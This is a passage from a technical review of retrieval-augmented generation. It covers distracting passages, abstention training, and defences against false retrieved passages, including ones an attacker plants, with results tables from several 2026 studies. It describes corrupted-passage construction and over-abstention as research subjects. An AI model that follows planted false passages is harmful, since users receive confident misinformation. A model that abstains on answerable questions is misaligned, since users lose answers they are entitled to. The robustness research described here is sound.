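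Such labels might still be useful with a different generator, because the seven models ranked passages similarly by distracting effect. Individual scores could still differ widely. A passage about early airbag patents scored 0.00 with Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.95 with Qwen-2.5-3B.

The score also makes false negatives more dangerous. The shop's help page says "two weeks", which supports the right answer, so the generator would rarely abstain and the page might score 0.98. If the check for supporting passages missed this page, it would appear to be a worse distractor than the warranty, and training would teach the retriever to rank the correct page lower.

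#### Collections without an answer

Better negatives can't help if the collection contains no supporting passage. Suppose the shop deletes both returns policies and the help page, and training has lowered the warranty's similarity to the question from 0.75 to 0.50. The furniture passage has a similarity of 0.20, so the warranty still ranks first. The AI-policy system answered from earlier years' defence Acts for the same reason.

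A developer could discard passages below a minimum similarity, but InfoNCE doesn't train the retriever to make such a cut-off meaningful. If every similarity for a question changes by the same amount c, the good passage's probability stays the same:

exp((s₊ + c)/τ) ÷ Σᵢ exp((sᵢ + c)/τ) = exp(s₊/τ) ÷ Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)

The loss is therefore the same whether A and B have similarities of 0.70 and 0.50 or of 0.40 and 0.20. A cut-off of 0.45 would accept B in the first case and reject A in the second. Every InfoNCE training example also includes a good passage, so the retriever is never trained on questions that the collection can't answer.

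### Fetching more passages

Retrieving more passages raises the chance that one supports the answer, but also brings in more distractors. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tested two to five passages on 500 questions from SQuAD. The table gives averages over four passage lengths, with and without reranking. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

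| Passages | Right source found | Answer in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 |

When the number of passages rose from three to five, the answer reached the prompt more often, but F1 fell by 0.114. Distraction may explain part of the drop. Muthyam acknowledges another possible cause, that the software cut off long prompts. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small, older model with a limit of 512 tokens, and inputs with five passages averaged 470. The question came after the passages, so a cut at the end of the prompt could have removed the question.

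Some individual results are also hard to explain by distraction. With passages of up to 140 tokens and no reranking, F1 rose from 0.322 with four passages to 0.524 with five. Li and colleagues' test on fictitious companies is better evidence that extra distractors do harm, because accuracy fell when they raised the number of documents from five to ten.

### Teaching the generator to abstain

Since the retriever always returns something, the generator has to recognise when the passages lack the answer. Training it on distracting passages doesn't necessarily teach this. *The Distracting Effect* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with five passages each. In half of the "Hard" training set, all five passages were distractors, but the model was still trained to give the right answer instead of abstaining. The table compares accuracy, in percent, after this training and after training on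 ordinary reranked results.

| Test questions | No fine-tuning | Reranked results | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer in passages | 56.7 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| Natural Questions, answer not in passages | 12.8 | 19.9 | 32.0 |
| TriviaQA, answer in passages | 86.4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| TriviaQA, answer not in passages | 39.8 | 58.4 | 68.9 |

The advantage over reranked results came entirely from questions whose answers weren't in the passages. The model presumably answered these from memory, so its answers were correct more often but not more faithful. The laptop customer would gain nothing, because the return period is only in the shop's documents.

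#### Abstaining when memory also fails

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train generators to abstain, but only when neither the passages nor the model's memory contains the answer. They use direct preference optimisation, as Mathur and colleagues did. If the model knows the answer and the passages are distracting, the preferred response is the right answer from memory. They therefore aim more for correctness than for faithfulness as defined here.

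ERA gives more weight to examples in which memory and passages conflict. Two small added components estimate whether there is support for an answer, one from the question alone and the other from the question with its passages. Each divides a total of 1 between "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". The conflict is:

κ = (memory supported × passages unsupported) + (memory unsupported × passages supported)

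Suppose the estimates, in that order, are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for memory and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the passages. Then κ = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57. The example's weight is 1 + κ × (1 − the passages' uncertainty) = 1 + 0.57 × 0.9 ≈ 1.51, compared with 1 if there were no conflict.

Shin and colleagues compared ERA with Divide-Then-Align (DTA), an earlier method that also uses preference training but not these estimates. The table gives percentages over three question sets.

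| Generator and method | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstentions that were right | Answered answerable questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DTA | 47.6 | 56.6 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ERA | 40.8 | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DTA | 59.6 | 48.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ERA | 75.9 | 50.6 | 53.7 |

ERA had the better overall balance with both generators, but the two generators made different mistakes. Qwen3-8B still answered 59.2% of the unanswerable questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered far fewer of them, but about half of its abstentions were on questions it should have answered.

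#### Training on paired contexts

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on pairs like those in PFaithBench. When the context was insufficient, the model received a reward of +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. When the context was sufficient, it received +1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining.

The table shows results on 791 questions from ConFiQA, a dataset not used in training. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training.

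| Generator | Answered without the evidence | Abstained despite the evidence | Right on both contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9 → 11.0 | 3.8 → 9.1 | 45.1 → 76.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.5 → 13.8 | 23.5 → 8.2 | 43.9 → 73.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2 → 5.8 | 8.2 → 13.7 | 59.3 → 75.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.1 → 18.6 | 5.7 → 13.4 | 42.0 → 62.8 |

All four models answered less often without evidence. Three of them also wrongly abstained on 5 to 8 more of every 100 questions that had sufficient context.

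The pairing appears to be essential. In another run, the sufficient contexts came from questions that needed several passages, and the insufficient ones from questions that needed only one. Llama-3.1-8B then abstained on 61.7% of answerable single-passage questions and answered 63.4% of unanswerable multi-passage ones. It seems to have learned to recognise which dataset a question came from instead of checking the evidence. A shop could cause the same problem by training its generator on answerable questions about returns and unanswerable ones about delivery.

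The share of questions the models handled correctly with both sufficient and insufficient context peaked when about half of the training examples had sufficient context. When none did, the share fell to zero because the models abstained too often. Both Llama models answered every unanswerable question when trained only on examples with sufficient context.

Whether abstention training is worthwhile depends partly on how often the retriever finds supporting passages. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B's rates on ConFiQA carry over to a shop whose retriever finds them for 75% of questions. For every 100 questions, training would prevent 0.25 × 34.9 = 8.7 unsupported answers and add 0.75 × 5.3 = 4.0 wrong abstentions. If the retriever improved to 90%, training would prevent only 3.5 unsupported answers and add 4.8 wrong abstentions. The shop would then have to decide whether an invented return period does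 more harm than an unnecessary "I don't know".

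## When retrieved passages are false and the model follows them

Training a generator to abstain doesn't protect it from passage C, the outdated returns policy, because C contains an answer, 30 days. False passages can get into a collection by accident, like the shop's forgotten file, or because someone planted them, which Tran and colleagues describe as a common attack on RAG systems.

### Why the retriever can't tell the two policies apart

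During training, the developer knows that the right answer is 14 days, so C can serve as a negative example. Suppose A (the current policy) and C both have a similarity of 0.70 to the question. With only these two passages and a temperature of 0.1, InfoNCE gives each a probability of 0.5, then pushes A's similarity up and C's down, each with a gradient of magnitude 5.

But the encoder's only input is the text, which is nearly identical in the two policies, so the easiest thing for it to learn is that "14 days" fits questions about returns better than "30 days". If the next customer asks about phones, for which the old policy allowed 14 days and the current one allows 30, the same preference would rank the old policy first.

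An encoder might do better on public facts, because it could learn which name goes with which event and score the true passage higher. The retriever would then have its own parametric memory, which would go out of date as the generator's does.

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the problem that a passage can match a question closely and still be wrong. The system splits documents into short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A language model rates the credibility of each fact in advance, and the search combines this rating with the similarity score. This might catch a claim that contradicts common knowledge, but it seems unlikely to help in the laptop example, since 14 and 30 days are both ordinary return periods.

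Developers could add other signals to the score:

- The date would settle the laptop question, if someone has recorded when each policy took effect. It would fail if the newest file were an unapproved draft.
- The source can separate an official website from a forum, but both policies come from the same shop.
- Agreement with other passages helps when errors are isolated. It does harm if staff copied the old policy into several help pages and updated only one.

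### How often models give up a right answer

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, asked five models questions, first without passages and then with passages that supported a wrong answer. They used three datasets. NQ-Swap replaces the right name in a document with another, ConflictBank pairs facts from Wikidata with misleading evidence written by a model, and CounterFact contains altered facts from research on editing what models know. The table shows the percentage of right answers in each condition.

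| Model | ConflictBank | NQ-Swap | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.4 → 15.0 | 70.0 → 27.0 | 84.6 → 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.2 → 12.0 | 91.5 → 42.0 | 92.8 → 36.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6 → 27.6 | 68.5 → 49.0 | 75.8 → 30.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.4 → 11.4 | 68.5 → 17.5 | 73.0 → 11.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 41.8 → 15.8 | 60.0 → 35.5 | 81.4 → 46.2 |

These drops happened even though the prompt included a warning that the passages might be misleading and an instruction to give the factually correct answer. Qwen2.5-14B must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 54% of the NQ-Swap questions it could otherwise answer correctly (49.5 of 91.5 points), and on at least 61% of the CounterFact ones. Larger models were not clearly more resistant, since Qwen3-32B dropped more than Llama-3-8B on all three datasets.

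The drops are probably larger than an operator would see on an ordinary mix of questions. Without passages, Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the NQ-Swap questions but only 37.2% of another set drawn from the same collection, Natural Questions. The NQ-Swap sample seems to contain unusually many questions that this model can answer from memory, so false passages can turn more right answers into wrong ones.

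#### Parametric override

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measures abandoned answers directly. The *parametric override rate* looks only at questions that the model answers correctly without passages:

parametric override rate = questions the model now gets wrong ÷ questions it got right from memory

The study used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. From memory, GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49 correctly. Each model then received three passages per question, of which none, one, two or all three were false. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false passages, with instructions to sound like an encyclopedia and differ subtly from the truth. Both models were prompted to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

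| False passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.378 | 0.417 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.419 | 0.479 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.459 | 0.583 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.568 | 0.563 |

Surprisingly, even with no false passages (top row), both models lost about four in ten of the answers they had known. Yigit-Sert suggests that the clean passages may have been noisy or incomplete. An automatic keyword search selected them from Wikipedia, so some probably didn't contain the answer.

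The confidence ratings fit this explanation. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2). Wrong answers from three false passages averaged 1.607 points higher than those from clean passages for GPT-4o, and 1.591 higher for Llama. Since no answer can score above 2, the wrong answers from clean passages must have averaged 0.41 or less. Most of them were therefore hedged, and some may have been abstentions, which the study counts as wrong if they don't state the correct fact. Wrong answers from the false passages were mostly assertive. For example, one model gave the correct answer from memory that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but gave 97 billion when two of its three passages were false.

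So the override rate understates how much the false passages changed. It also doesn't show a clear number of false passages at which the models abandon their answers. For GPT-4o, the rates correspond to 28, 31, 34 and 42 abandoned answers out of 74, a steady rise with a somewhat larger last step. For Llama, the count rises by only five at two false passages, which Yigit-Sert sees as a sharp break, then falls by one when all three passages are false. (Llama's published rates fit 48 known questions better than 49.) The overall effect of false passages on accuracy was statistically significant for both models (p = 0.004 and 0.003).

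#### Longer answers and a newer model

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested longer answers, such as biographies. Each question came with 20 passages from the web. GPT-4o-mini rewrote some or all of them to contain at least one factual error while keeping most of the words. The scores below are averages over four question sets. They combine the share of an answer's claims that a separate web search supports with whether the answer makes enough supported claims, so they measure correctness, not faithfulness.

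| Generator | No passages | All true | Half false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.88 | 85.32 | 53.88 | 39.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.33 | 82.69 | 54.40 | 37.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.62 | 70.64 | 41.71 | 25.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.73 | 82.15 | 45.12 | 32.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.75 | 72.11 | 46.64 | 30.89 |

GPT-5-mini, a small model and the newest generator in these three studies, did no better than GPT-4o-mini when every passage was false. None of the studies tested a current frontier model, which might resist false passages better, so these rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for the strongest systems of late 2026.

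### What makes a model follow a false passage

**The number of false passages** matters, but its effect differs between tests. In Eletter and colleagues' results, corrupting half the passages caused more than half the damage of corrupting all of them (62% to 75%). GPT-4o's answers in Yigit-Sert's test changed much less when one of three passages was false. That test used short questions that each turned on a single fact, whereas a long biography can pick up a separate error from each altered passage.

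**Warning the model** that passages may be misleading reduces false answers but leaves many. When Jin and colleagues instead told the models to answer strictly from the passages, 80.6% of answers gave the false answer, averaged over the five models and three conflict sets (calculated from the published scores). With the warning, 57.9% still did, and only 25.8% were right. When the passages were true, no model lost more than four points from the warning on any of the three ordinary question sets. The warning seems worth including in a prompt for questions about public facts, but it is clearly not enough.

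Models are probably also more likely to follow a falsehood when it is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Four of the five models lost a larger share of their right answers on ConflictBank, where a language model wrote the misleading evidence, than on NQ-Swap, where a randomly substituted name may clash with the rest of the document. The two sets also differ in subject and in how well the models answer without the passages. To isolate the effect of plausibility, researchers would have to give a model several false versions of the same passage, ranging from likely to absurd.

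**The model's confidence in its own answer** is the least settled of the four. Phi-4 knew fewer of the CounterFact answers than Qwen3-32B (81.4% against 84.6%) but kept far more of them (46.2% against 10.0%), so a model that knows more answers doesn't necessarily keep more of them. These are averages for whole models, and a model could still resist false passages more often on the questions where it is surest. TruthfulQA isn't well suited to testing this, because its questions target facts that people, and perhaps models, are often unsure about.

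### Ignoring a passage that should be followed

The same models also make the opposite mistake of not following the passages. On NQ-Swap, when instructed to answer strictly from the passages, they gave the name in the document in only 50.0% (Llama-3-8B) to 63.0% of answers. Contrastive decoding and much of the work on faithfulness aim to fix this failure.

A fixed preference for passages or memory can't correct both mistakes. If a developer makes the generator trust passages more, it will use A and repeat C more often. If the developer makes it trust memory more, it will do both less often. Jin and colleagues' comparison with earlier methods shows that this trade-off can be large. One method asks the model for its confidence in its own answer and in the passage's answer, then uses a rule to pick between them. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 27.0% to 77.5%, but lowered it from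 90.4% to 41.8% on SQuAD, where the passages were true.

If a model does not follow a false passage and answers from memory instead, the answer is unfaithful even when it is correct. A defence against false passages can therefore raise the rate of unfaithful answers while making the system more reliable.

### Training that rewards following the passages

#### The contrastive likelihood reward

In CTRL-RAG, Tan and colleagues base their contrastive reward on how much less probable an answer becomes without its most important supporting document:

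E(y) = ln P(y | q, D) − min_d ln P(y | q, D without d)

Here y is the answer, q is the question and D is the full set of documents. The minimum runs over the documents labelled as supporting. The reward is then:

R(y) = E(y) ÷ √T if E(y) > τ, and 0 otherwise

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and τ is a threshold that removes small or negative effects. The square root is a compromise between dividing by T, which held back learning, and not correcting for length, which taught the model to write long, repetitive answers until it hit the limit.

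Suppose "14 days" is four tokens long, and its log-probability is −0.4 with passage A in the prompt and −4.4 without it. Then E is 4.0, and the reward is 4.0 ÷ 2 = 2.0 if the threshold is below 4.

If the prompt instead contains C, and the training labels wrongly mark it as supporting, the wrong answer, "30 days", could earn the same reward of 2.0. If the model gives the correct answer, "14 days", from memory, removing C makes that answer more probable, so E is negative and the reward is zero.

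Tan and colleagues' preferred version multiplies this reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each group of sampled answers, by a correctness score of 0 or 1. This stops the training from rewarding "30 days", but it doesn't reward the right answer either:

| Answer, with only C in the prompt | Rescaled reward | Correctness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 0 | 1 | 0 |

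The algorithm learns from differences between the rewards in a group. Here the rewards are equal, so the model gets no training in how to resist C. Adding the two scores with equal weights, instead of multiplying them, would give each answer a reward of 1, and the rewards would still be equal.

False passages are rare in the training data, which came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where the supporting documents are normally true. The faithfulness test, PRGB, replaces facts with placeholders so that a model can't answer from memory. The table gives accuracy on PRGB in percent. All the models had the same initial fine-tuning.

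| Reward | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Qwen3-8B, without | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | Qwen3-30B-A3B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 74.1 | 84.5 | 73.8 |
| Correctness only | 86.7 | 76.6 | 85.9 | 76.7 |
| Contrastive likelihood only | 88.1 | 76.6 | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| Product of the two | 89.4 | 77.6 | 88.9 | 79.3 |

The gains over a plain correctness reward are uneven. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the contrastive reward alone added nothing, although the accompanying text reports a lead of more than 3 points in every comparison.

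The larger model also came to depend more on its documents. In one comparison, its accuracy was 83.8% with documents and 27.9% without, a difference of 55.9 points, compared with 42.9 points for a publicly released model of the same size. Following the documents is correct on PRGB and the other question sets. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't account for cases where the documents are wrong and the model's memory is right, and that it may penalise a correct answer in those cases. The experiments don't measure how often the trained models repeat false claims from documents, but greater dependence could plausibly make them do so more often.

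#### Training on altered answers

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, go further and create false passages on purpose, as training material. They started with 174,640 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA, most of which came with a passage that contains the answer. Their software processes each question in four steps:

1. It finds the named entity in the passage that matches the answer, such as a person, place, organisation or date.
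2. It picks another entity of the same type from a bank of 76,953, requiring a roughly similar length.
3. It replaces every occurrence of the original entity in the passage.
4. It records the new entity as the answer the model should learn to give.

Replacing the correct answers in the passages with false ones produced 99,094 examples. Most rejections happened because the software couldn't match the answer to a named entity. In one of the examples, the question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858. The altered passage names Kiyomori instead of Bernadette Soubirous, and the model should answer "Kiyomori". The researchers argue that only a conflict between the passage and what the model already knows can show whether the model is following the passage or happens to agree with it.

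If the laptop question went through this process, the software might replace "14 days" in passage A with "30 days". The result would be close to passage C, with "30 days" as the target. Every example is therefore designed to train the model to repeat the wrong answer in its context. It is an open question whether the model would do the same with real passages that are false. Ju and colleagues state that they haven't yet trained or tested any model on the data.

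The quality of the examples is also less certain than the reported 100% pass rate suggests. The checks covered 200 examples, all from SQuAD, and tested such things as whether the new entity appears and the old one is gone, but not whether the passage makes sense. One altered TriviaQA passage places Amritsar in Illinois and mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". Another printed example asks which island group uses the rufiyaa and gives "Sri Lanka" as the target, but the passage beside it still says the Maldives, which may be an error in the table. If the data contain such cases, they would train the model to give a false answer that the passage doesn't support. An AI research agent built the dataset and drafted the paper, with people supervising and correcting the work.

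Training on implausible swaps could also teach a model to follow only passages that contain something odd. Ju and colleagues keep the original passage with each altered one, so a developer could train on both. If the developer also varied the instruction, the model would learn to follow the passage when told to and to question it otherwise.

### Weighing passages against memory

Jin and colleagues' own method, Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), makes the preference depend on the instruction. It needs no training. For each token, the model computes three sets of probabilities:

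- p_user comes from the ordinary prompt, with the question and passages.
- p_ctx comes from a prompt that tells the model to follow the most relevant snippet of the passages.
- p_mem comes from prompts without any passages. It is the average over three differently worded prompts.

IGD combines them as follows and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_final ∝ p_user × (p_ctx ÷ p_mem)^λ

A positive λ moves the answer towards the passages, and a negative λ moves it towards the model's memory. Ordinary contrastive decoding always moves the answer towards the passages.

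The size of λ depends on how strongly p_ctx and p_mem disagree, and is zero if they are close. Its sign depends on a starting assumption about how far to trust the passages, 0.9 if the user asks for answers strictly from them and 0.3 if the user asks for the truth. If the prediction from memory or the passages is much more decisive than the other, the preference between them can shift or reverse. IGD shrinks λ if the favoured source looks unreliable, for example if the three memory prompts give different answers.

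Here is an example with invented probabilities, based on the passage that gives the brain 97 billion neurons.

| Next token | p_user | p_ctx | p_mem | p_final, λ = −0.4 | p_final, λ = +0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "97" | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| "86" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

The method would set λ to one of these two values for a request for the truth and to the other for a request to follow the passages, if both sources were equally decisive and fully reliable and the maximum strength were 1. Given the same false passage, the same model answers 86 billion with one value and 97 billion with the other.

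IGD handles clear conflicts with a separate rule before decoding starts. It uses the memory answer if the memory prompts agree on it and favour it at least three to one over the passage's answer, unless the ordinary prompt favours the passage's answer.

#### What the method gains and costs

With the request for the truth, IGD raised accuracy on every conflict set for all five models. Qwen2.5-14B went from 42.0% to 77.0% on NQ-Swap and from 36.0% to 89.4% on CounterFact. But accuracy fell on every set with true passages. The table gives average changes in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the share of questions that would have to come with false passages for the gains to outweigh the losses.

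| Model | With true passages | With false passages | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −2.4 | +48.4 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −4.8 | +43.9 | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.9 | +23.2 | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | −2.8 | +29.2 | 9% |
| Phi-4 14B | −4.1 | +24.4 | 14% |

For Qwen2.5-14B, IGD breaks even when about 10% of questions retrieve misleading evidence, because the gain on those questions (0.10 × 43.9) is about equal to the loss on the rest (0.90 × 4.8). On these figures, IGD would reduce accuracy if the retriever returned misleading evidence for only one question in fifty. The break-even share would be higher still on questions that the model knows less well than those in the conflict sets, because there would be fewer right answers to recover. Jin and colleagues found that stronger corrections recovered more right answers from false passages but lost more from true ones, so tuning can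 change this trade-off but not remove it.

A model pushed away from a false answer may still not give the right one. On the conflict sets, IGD reduced the share of answers that followed the false passage from 57.9% to 22.5% and raised the share of right answers to 58.3%. The share of refusals and other mistakes rose from about 16% to 19%.

IGD can recover only what the model remembers, and no model has learned the shop's return period in the laptop question. All three memory prompts might still produce "30 days" because that period is common, and IGD would treat their agreement as a sign of reliable memory. If asked for the truth, it could then replace the right answer from passage A with this guess. If asked to follow the passages when C is in the prompt, it would give C's answer more firmly. IGD is better suited to questions about well-known facts, where memory is an independent check.

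Better evidence selection didn't help it either. When Jin and colleagues used GPT-5 to choose the snippet for p_ctx, the share of suitable snippets rose from 83% to 99% on true passages and from 79% to 87% on false ones, but final accuracy fell slightly.

### Checking claims across passages

MIRAGE, Eletter and colleagues' method, looks for disagreement among the passages themselves. It treats each sentence as a claim and compares claims from different passages that share enough words. A small language model judges whether one claim supports or contradicts the other. MIRAGE also runs extra searches for evidence against the top claims. It then scores every claim:

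score = ln(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × similarity

n is the number of other claims that support this one. Trust depends on the website, from 0.9 for Wikipedia to 0.2 for a forum, and similarity is the retriever's score, scaled so that the highest is 1.

Next, MIRAGE computes a total for the set of claims by adding their scores and the strength of the support between them, then subtracting the strength of the contradictions. It removes claims one at a time as long as this raises the total. The generator receives the remaining claims only if they come from at least two web domains and at most 98% of the links between them are contradictions. Otherwise, it answers from memory, with an instruction to avoid speculation and state its uncertainty.

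| Generator | All true | Half false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.56 | 83.43 | 78.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.57 | 80.52 | 73.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.36 | 71.91 | 70.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.09 | 74.87 | 72.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.45 | 74.96 | 71.44 |

With half the passages false, GPT-5-mini scored 80.52 with MIRAGE, compared with 54.40 with ordinary RAG and 70.33 without passages. This is the most useful result, because it means MIRAGE kept some of the benefit of the true passages. With all passages false, the final check rejected the evidence for every question, so the scores come from the model's memory. They are slightly higher than the scores without passages in the earlier table, and Eletter and colleagues attribute this to the more cautious prompt.

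The perfect rejection rate is somewhat suspect. Removing the requirement for two domains lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on all-false passages from 78.00 to 57.31, while removing the limit on contradictions lowered it only to 74.18. The false passages were rewritten versions of the same 20 pages, so it isn't obvious why they would come from fewer websites. The rewriting prompt forbade web addresses, and MIRAGE labels a passage's domain "unknown" if it can't find an address. If the altered passages lost their addresses, they would all count as one source and fail the two-domain check for a reason unrelated to their errors. A new test in which every altered passage keeps its address would show whether this happened.

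#### When the passages share an error

GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately in this test, so two passages would rarely contain the same mistake. Real errors, however, often spread by copying, and Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE may treat misinformation as trustworthy when it is repeated across sources.

Suppose two other websites have copied the shop's old policy. Each of the three copies is supported by the other two, so it scores at least ln 3 ≈ 1.10 before trust and similarity are added. The current policy has no support, so even with the highest trust and similarity it scores only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.75. Removing it gives up 0.75 in score but eliminates three contradictions, each with a strength of up to 1. The remaining claims agree, come from three domains and pass the final check, so the generator receives "30 days" as a verified claim.

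If the shop's private collection contains only documents from its own domain, they can never meet the two-domain requirement, so MIRAGE would reject even a correct policy and the generator would have to guess from what it learned in training. The shop could lower the requirement to one domain, but in the published test, requiring two domains provided most of the protection when every passage was false. A simpler safeguard is to delete the old policy, or to store an expiry date with each policy and exclude expired ones from the search.
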